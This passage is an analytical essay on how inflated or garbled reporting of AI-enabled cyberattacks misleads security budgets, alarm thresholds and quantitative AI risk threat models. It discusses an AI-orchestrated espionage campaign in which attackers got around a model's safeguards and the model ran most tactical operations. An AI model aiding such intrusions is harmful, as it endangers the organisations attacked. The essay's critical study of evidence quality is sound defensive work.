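The data also stop at the end of 2025. CyberScoop reports that Unit 42 was investigating an attack in which an intruder's agent framework exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. Unit 42's Rubin estimated that the same attack would have taken at least ten days without AI. A company facing that intruder would still need to fix its applications, but it would have much less time to do so.

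### What security chiefs fear and fund

The surveys show plenty of concern about AI, but firms that sell security advice ran most of them. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 310 security leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion and found that AI-powered attacks were the threat they most anticipated over the next two to three years. It also found "persistent gaps in foundational controls". Organisations can fear AI-powered attacks and still neglect basic controls, though the survey doesn't show that one causes the other.

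PwC, another consultancy, asked business and technology executives about their budget priorities. SC Media's *AI-based security among top budget priorities* reports that 36% put AI in their top three, ahead of cloud security and network security. Much of that money may be going to AI tools for defence, which a company could buy to save labour even if it didn't fear AI attacks.

Evanta (2026), which runs events for executives, reports that 43% of security chiefs plan to put resources into AI. It presents AI's jump to the top of their priorities as evidence of the subject's rapid rise, although it says elsewhere that "Enabling and Protecting AI" was a new option in the survey, so nobody could have chosen it the year before. The option also combines securing a company's own AI, using AI to manage risk, and defending against attackers who use AI. Only the last has much to do with reports of AI-enabled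 attacks.

RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality industry's security body, collected figures on actual spending. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* describes the growth as gradual, although security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue in 2025, an increase of almost a third. We can't tell from either the description or the percentage how much of the new money went on AI, or what it displaced.

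No published study seems to link exposure to reporting on AI attacks with security spending. The nearest evidence is older and less direct. Gillin (2019) describes a report in which Tenable said that alarming headlines can "completely derail a vulnerability management program", even at organisations the news doesn't affect. That was before ChatGPT, and Tenable had an interest in protecting such programmes because it sells software for them. In an experiment by Beebe, Young and Chang, people who make security investment decisions reversed their preferences between risky budget options depending on how the researchers framed the options. The experiment wasn't about news or AI, but its results make it more believable that the wording of a news story could change a budget.

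Researchers could cheaply and directly test whether inflated reporting harms security spending by giving one group of security chiefs an accurate account of an attack and another group an inflated one, then asking both to divide the same budget. Until someone does this, the harm remains unproven.

### A wrong headline with sound advice

Some errors probably do little damage. Verizon's press release for its May 2026 report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), announced that 31% of breaches start with exploited flaws "in an AI world". The 31% covers flaws exploited with or without AI. Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) called these flaws "AI-detected vulnerabilities". Another version of the story, Shepardson's *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*,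 omits that phrase, but copies of the first are still online.

Hackread then stated in the headline of its *Verizon DBIR* that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. Three days after Verizon's report came out, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, repeated this in the title of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), citing Hackread.

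Verizon has a similar figure that is about AI. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious cyber activity. Exploiting flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, which is a share of the help these users sought, not of breaches. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* avoided the confusion and explained that Verizon blamed the rise mainly on organisations falling behind with patches.

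ThaiCERT nevertheless told its readers to patch quickly, control access and prepare for incidents. This advice didn't depend on what the AI had done, so anyone who followed it would have been better protected.

### When a team builds on the wrong number

A reporting error is more dangerous when defenders use it to configure their security tools. Suppose a company reads that AI intruders make thousands of requests per second, a figure Anthropic withdrew after a day, and sets an alarm to go off at 1,000 per second. The alarm would miss an intruder making five requests per second.

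The wrong speed would also distort the company's plans for responding. At five requests per second, 10,000 requests take about 33 minutes, which gives a person on duty a chance to step in. At 5,000 per second they take two seconds, so a company that believed the higher figure might reasonably decide that only automatic blocking could help.

Lowering the alarm threshold to five requests per second wouldn't solve the problem, because a browser can send dozens while loading one web page. Anthropic's figure probably didn't measure traffic reaching a victim. An intruder's behaviour is a better guide. For example, the FBI's list of signs includes using a password moments after it first became visible to the intruder. Nobody seems to have documented a real company making the mistake with the alarm.

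Reporting on how long defenders have to respond has contained a similar error. Palo Alto Networks reported that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes in 2025, down from 285 minutes in 2024. The median was two days. Milburn (2026), in *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026*, reported the drop from five hours to 72 minutes without mentioning that it applied only to the fastest quarter of intrusions.

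Preparing for the fastest intruders is sensible, but a team that thinks they are typical may neglect the slow ones. Mandiant found that the median time before an organisation learned of an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14. Intrusions involving a stealthy backdoor called Brickstorm went undetected for an average of 393 days, and companies commonly keep logs for only 90. A company that put all its money into faster response could find such an intruder but no longer have the logs showing how they got in.

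Readers can misjudge the cause of faster attacks even when the reported speed is correct. Mandiant also found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The company attributes the drop to groups working together more closely, with the first often installing the second's tools during the break-in, though the change looks like AI automation. Mandiant advises treating minor malware alerts as urgent, a step that a team looking for AI could easily miss.

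### The wrong mechanism and the wrong remedy

Security Arsenal, in its post about the Palo Alto Networks report, claims that attackers use AI to rewrite malware continuously, which makes "traditional hash-based detection obsolete". A hash is a file's fingerprint, and matching fingerprints was a weak defence long before AI. The report's text doesn't mention hash-based detection. A reader who took "hash-based detection" to mean all existing detection would think current security products no longer work.

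But Palo Alto Networks' existing products caught every AI-related sample that reached a customer. Unit 42's account of the fake recipe program describes how they caught one. The file carried a valid signature, so it passed the first checks. The software then detected that programs by that signer were rare in the organisation and that the file's contents appeared to be compressed or encrypted. Finally, Unit 42's cloud service ran the file in isolation and identified it as malware. The same checks would have worked just as well on a program written by hand.

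Unit 42's mid-2025 result can't cover unrecognised malware, because Unit 42 searched only for samples that someone had already identified. A company that cancelled its testing because "existing tools catch everything" would also be making a mistake, since the ransomware operator Sophos caught in 2026 had AI agents revise anything that security products detected.

Security Arsenal bases its recommendations on its description of the threat. It recommends blocking the public addresses of AI services unless the business needs them. That would hinder malware that calls a model while running, but do nothing about malware that a model only helped write. It also recommends email filters with "AI-rewrite detection" and tells readers to look for bulk emails with "high linguistic accuracy" from new or unverified domains. Checking the domains is useful, and the practice is much older than ChatGPT. Good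 grammar is a poor warning sign because most legitimate business email has it.

The omissions may do more harm. The post's list of immediate actions includes scanning code for leaked keys but omits installing security updates and strengthening logins. According to the report it summarises, 22% of break-ins were due to exploited flaws, and almost 90% of cases involved identity weaknesses. Someone who read only the post would come away with very different priorities from someone who read only the report.

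### Whether alarm can pay for the basics

People who worry more about disbelief can fairly reply that alarm may win money for work that needed doing anyway. AI has made some of that work more urgent. In May 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) published 26 CVEs, numbered entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, after using frontier AI models to scan more than 130 of its products. It usually publishes fewer than five a month. Attackers weren't exploiting any of the 26, but customers who run the products themselves still had to install the fixes.

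If other software makers do the same, the backlog will grow quickly. In 2025 the median organisation already had 16 flaws from CISA's list to fix, up from 11. Verizon advises readers to prepare for many more patches as AI helps find flaws. Although CSIS warns about focusing on the wrong fight, it calls rapid patching "an operational necessity".

But money may not be the main obstacle. In a survey described in an article on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, insufficient budget came near the bottom of the reasons security chiefs gave for struggling with AI-powered threats. One of the top reasons was "insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures", which implies that the remedy is more AI.

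Verizon also found that, in every year it examined, 60–70% of instances of the flaws on CISA's list were still open a week after detection. Teams therefore have to choose what to fix first, and a false picture of the threat could lead them to choose badly. Of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day, 80% had entered the public catalogue before 2024. A team that spent its new money only on the latest AI-discovered flaws would leave those older ones open.

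So the reply is right about patching, but that argument works only if someone directs money to patching. A headline about unstoppable AI malware gives an executive no particular reason to pay for updates to an old firewall.

### Checks before acting on a report

How much checking a report needs depends on what the reader plans to do. Updating internet-facing machines and adopting logins that resist phishing are worthwhile even if every sentence about AI is wrong. Buying a new product, changing an alarm or dropping an existing defence can depend on the details, and then these checks are worth the time:

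1. Follow the links back to whoever examined the evidence. ThaiCERT's alert leads to Hackread, and Hackread's story leads to Verizon, so the three are one source.
2. Find out whether there was a victim. Unit 42 found that many samples had sat in folders with names such as "research" or "analysis", or that a research organisation had uploaded them just once.
3. Identify the step that AI performed and the evidence for it. Logs of an attacker's conversations with a model are much stronger evidence than tidy comments in a script.
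4. Write out what each number counts, including the group and the period. "72 minutes" becomes "72 minutes or less, in the fastest quarter of one company's cases".
5. Look for corrections at both the top and the bottom of the original page, and use the date of the data, not of publication. Verizon's 2026 report describes breaches up to October 2025.
6. Ask whether the remedy would stop the attack described. If it would only stop a different kind of attack, the writer has probably misunderstood the mechanism or has something to sell.
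7. Apply the same checks to reassuring reports, and consider what the investigators couldn't have seen. A victim's computer may hold no trace of AI that ran on the attacker's.
8. Try a new alarm on a simulated attack at the reported speed and on a month of the organisation's own logs. The first test shows whether the alarm would catch the intruder, and the second shows how often it would go off for nothing.

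## What the errors do to models of AI risk

Governments and AI companies use threat models to judge how dangerous an AI system is and what safeguards it needs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that such assessments draw mainly on safety tests, incident monitoring and expert judgement. Only incident monitoring depends directly on accounts of attacks. The damage from a reporting error therefore depends on which part of the threat model uses the faulty report.

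### How a threat model works

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sketches a simple case, in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose phishing messages, then attack smaller companies with ransomware. A modeller who wants a number from this story needs four quantities:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

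*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack as a series of necessary steps, so an attack succeeds only if every step does. If three steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps worked, the whole attack has a 10% chance.

Uplift can come from any of the four quantities. Suppose ten groups each make 200 attempts a year and 10% succeed, which gives 200 successful attacks. If AI lets each group make 300 attempts and raises the success rate to 12%, there are 360 successful attacks, or 80% more. Small gains also multiply across steps, so if each of an attack's three steps becomes 10% more likely to work, the attack becomes about 33% more likely to succeed.

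The table shows where Murray and colleagues got each quantity.

| Quantity | Without AI | Change due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Police, vendor and press figures on criminal groups | Expert judgement, tied to test scores |
| Attempts | Victim counts and estimates of how much a group can do | The same |
| Success at each step | Case studies and industry surveys | The same |
| Harm | Ransom payments and recovery costs | The same |

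Incident reports supply most of the middle column and almost none of the last. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two tests. The tests were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The experts made their estimates separately, discussed them, then made them again. The experts did this for only one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible values.

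A false claim about how many attacks use AI therefore can't enter the calculation directly, but it could influence the estimates of the experts, who read the news, or of Claude, which was trained on web pages that may include the claim. Nobody seems to have tested this. In the one risk model where the researchers could compare them, Claude's estimates of actors, attempts and harm were up to 70% lower than the human experts', so they show no obvious sign of being inflated by exaggerated claims.

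One incident report did shape the models. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities, and cite Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 campaign as evidence that attackers can get around safeguards. Anthropic was well placed to know that, and the point doesn't depend on the disputed 80–90% figure. But Hughes and colleagues found signs on criminal forums that safeguards prevent some harm, so the assumption may fit government hackers better than ordinary fraudsters.

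### Errors in ordinary crime statistics

The baseline, the estimate of harm without AI, is more exposed to bad reporting. Murray and colleagues publish their working for one example, groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. They treat LockBit as a typical source of such attacks and cite the same June 2023 CISA advisory that the MIT ransomware paper used to label LockBit an AI user. They cite it for what it documents, which is how LockBit's affiliates work with ordinary tools. They don't cite the MIT paper.

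To estimate the number of such groups, they start with 700 ransomware affiliates and narrow these to 80 groups of the right size with the right targets. They then need the share that use double extortion, which means both stealing and encrypting data. They choose 40%, from a list of statistics on the website Firewall Times, because it was the "most directly usable" number. Other sources they list found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have involved encryption.

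The 40% may also be a misreading. In the list as the researchers quote it, 40.9% of attacks involve a second extortion method, 30.4% involve three threats and another 7.2% involve four. If the 40.9% covers every attack with two or more threats, only 3.3% have exactly two, which seems oddly low. If the three percentages don't overlap, they total 78.5%. After the last step, which keeps the 29% that break in through a software flaw, the first reading leaves about nine groups and the second about 18, both within the researchers' range of 1 to 40.

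They rejected a worse number, one source's count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. They worked out that this would mean 160,000 attempts a year for each of about 3,000 criminals, which they found "incredibly high", and suspected that such totals count every phishing email or scan.

The paper seems to change units by mistake. It defines an affiliate as a group of about ten people. LockBit's 190 affiliates had about 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three successful attacks per affiliate per year. The paper later treats three or four as the yearly rate for each person and multiplies it by ten. With a 10% chance of success, that gives 350 attempts per group per year instead of 35. Some of the evidence did concern individuals, since two men who pleaded guilty had each carried out at least four to six attacks a year. The final estimate of 200 relies more on how much work ten people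 could do, but its range of 75 to 500 still excludes 35.

These errors distort estimates of harm more than estimates of uplift. If there are twice as many groups as the modeller thought, harm doubles both with and without AI, so the percentage increase stays the same while the extra damage in dollars doubles. The total damage from cybercrime is even less certain. Murray and colleagues put it in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the title of the article they cite for this gives a possible total of $1.2–1.5 trillion by the end of 2025. A 10% uplift could then mean from $20 billion to $150 billion in extra damage.

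### Why the share of AI attacks doesn't measure uplift

Someone building a simpler model might use the share of attacks that involve AI as a measure of risk. Out of 1,000 ransomware incidents, 808 would be AI-enabled using the MIT paper's figure of 80.8%, and 26 using 2.6%, the share if only FunkSec counts as an AI user. The first number is 31 times the second, but neither shows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

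| AI-enabled incidents per 1,000 | How many needed AI to happen | Incidents in a world without AI | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 808 | None | 1,000 | 0% |
| 808 | All | 192 | 421% |
| 26 | None | 1,000 | 0% |
| 26 | All | 974 | 2.7% |

If criminals used chatbots only to correct their spelling, the share could be 80.8% and the uplift close to zero. A share of 2.6% could involve more uplift if the criminals couldn't have carried out those 26 attacks without AI. The last column also doesn't measure harm. AI might add no attacks but still make each one cost victims more, for example by finding the most damaging files to steal.

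Believing the 80.8% figure would also have undermined the baseline. Murray and colleagues used crime figures mostly from the previous two or three years, assuming that few attackers benefited from AI then. If AI had driven four-fifths of ransomware in 2024, that year's figures would already include its effect, and using them as a baseline would make the uplift from AI look too small.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also separates uplift from autonomy, in which AI is the main operator and carries out the whole attack. The 80–90% figure from the GTG-1002 campaign describes autonomy, so entering it in a model as uplift would be the same mistake as entering the 80.8% figure.

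### Errors in collections of incidents

Many people who assess AI risk start with a database or reference site. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers press stories about AI and distinguishes incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. Its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* covers PromptLock, the university prototype that ESET had taken for possible criminal work. The AI-generated summary correctly says that nobody had deployed it maliciously, and the entry's label is "AI hazard".

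The notes on individual stories are less reliable. Three of the five listed describe a hazard, but two describe an incident with real harm. One of those two, on a story headed "First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered", is justified on the grounds that the program encrypts people's files and so "directly leads to harm". This confuses what the program can do with what it has done. The other is on a general article about ransomware and may refer to different attacks. Counting stories by their notes would therefore give two incidents here, although counting entries would give none. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites the monitor, so the classifications can influence policy.

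The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, files the GTG-1002 campaign as a single incident with 34 reports attached. This grouping is sensible because the reports are not 34 separate pieces of evidence. Two of them retell Anthropic's account: EdTech Innovation Hub's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign using Claude Code* (2025) and a bitcoin news site's *Anthropic Warns Cyberattack Barriers Have Fallen as AI Capabilities Accelerate* (2025).

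They also disagree about whether fully autonomous attacks are feasible, which matters a great deal to a threat model. EdTech Innovation Hub correctly reports that Claude's false results remained an obstacle to such attacks. The bitcoin site says the campaign showed that they "remain feasible" despite the false results, and later calls them feasible "at scale". A modeller who read only the bitcoin site's story might assume that attackers no longer need skilled people.

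Counting reports instead of incidents would mostly measure press attention. Suppose a database has ten incidents one year, nine with two reports each and one with 34, for a total of 52 reports. The next year it has ten incidents with two reports each. Reports have fallen by 62%, but the number of incidents hasn't changed. Counting incidents also leaves out the number of targets and the number of successful break-ins, both of which a threat model needs. The entry with 34 reports covers about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins, but it counts as one incident.

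The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, has a page on the same campaign that still includes the withdrawn figure of thousands of requests per second and an argument based on it. Nobody has maintained the wiki since May 2026, so a correction is unlikely.

The old speed could badly distort a threat model, because speed affects the number of attempts. Suppose an attack on one organisation takes 100,000 requests. At five requests per second, a group could attack about four organisations a day. At 5,000 per second, it could attack more than 4,000. The modeller could catch the error by comparing the result with the actual campaign, which had about 30 targets.

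### How official assessments use the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) avoids the mistake of attributing every increase in attacks to AI. For each type of threat, it separates the trend in attacks from the evidence that attackers use AI, then assesses whether AI contributed to the trend. According to the report, AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, while its contribution to stolen data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes.

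Their evidence still comes mostly from companies. Ten of the eleven quotations they give as evidence of attackers' AI use have the asterisk they use to mark company publications. One quotation, under the words "Confirmed use of AI systems in real operations", states only that an escalation "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI". That doesn't confirm any use, although others beside it provide better support.

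*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses incidents mainly to explain why the subject is urgent. Its introduction correctly gives the 80–90% as a share of "tactical operations", but also says the campaign ran "with minimal human oversight", although people had approved the break-ins and chosen which data to take. The introduction is inconsistent about an earlier extortion campaign against 17 organisations. It first says the criminal "watched as the system autonomously" scanned and broke into networks, then says people were heavily involved in directing the work. Readers could misjudge how quickly autonomy had grown.

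The agreement between these publications is weaker evidence than it looks because they share contributors. Malcolm Murray, lead author of the nine risk models, also led part of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Jessica Newman worked on both that report and the paper on thresholds.

AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, depend much less on press accounts. Jackson and colleagues compared the versions from 2024 and 2025 and found that most define danger by what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Magic, a smaller developer, asks whether its model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. Meta starts from harmful outcomes and works back to the abilities they would require, such as solving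 complex hacking challenges at a professional's level.

Developers check such abilities with their own tests. Bengio and colleagues describe how, in a different field, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. A false newspaper story wouldn't have changed those results. But outsiders often can't check a company's tests either. Jackson and colleagues also complain that many cyber thresholds are "weakly connected to empirical evidence". They want developers to combine tests with evidence about real attackers, which would make the thresholds more realistic but also more likely to be distorted by reporting errors.

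### Overstating the present and missing the future

Inflated incident reports make the current harm from AI look worse than it is. A government that believed the 80.8% figure might conclude that controlling AI models would prevent most ransomware. If AI made little difference to those attacks, the controls would prevent few of them, and officials might neglect stolen passwords and unpatched software.

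Discounting every doubtful report can make a model underestimate the number of attacks. Suppose ten agent-run attacks happen in a year and outsiders have a 10% chance of confirming each one. The chance that they confirm none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and in that case a modeller who accepted only confirmed cases would enter zero.

Tests can show that models are getting better at hacking before any incident does. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, leading models solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 that November. Someone who dismissed the account as marketing could still have seen the improvement in the scores.

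A risk model based on tests is less exposed to bad reporting, because researchers can repeat a test and a misleading headline doesn't change the score. But test scores can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI model may score too high because the answers were in its training data, or too low because the testers didn't give it the right tools. An AI model may also fail at a step where a human partner could easily have helped it.

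The hardest problem is turning a score into uplift. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link the two, so they asked experts. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was three times lower than the baseline. For the ransomware model, human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than Claude did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, a gap larger than most errors in reporting on AI attacks.

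Tests of hacking skill such as Cybench also miss much of what limits crime. Murray and colleagues had no suitable test for social engineering and didn't model defenders' responses. Hughes and colleagues note that criminal businesses often struggle to grow because of dull work such as managing customers and turning stolen money into cash. In the ransomware example, about 30% of victims pay. The experts Claude invented expected better-written demands to change this very little, because payment depends more on victims' backups, insurance and finances.

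Incident evidence helps check these predictions. If tests suggest that AI should have doubled the number of attacks of a certain kind, but investigators see no increase, criminals may not have adopted AI, defenders may have stopped the attacks, or the attacks may be leaving no trace. Forum posts and telemetry can help distinguish these explanations if reports describe them accurately.

Tests also go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption, but by December unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption in use. Murray and colleagues' "state of the art" was a model that solved 12.5% of BountyBench in 2025. They estimated some uplift even at that level in seven of the nine scenarios, but advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. Citing those results to describe AI in December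 2026 will probably understate the risk.
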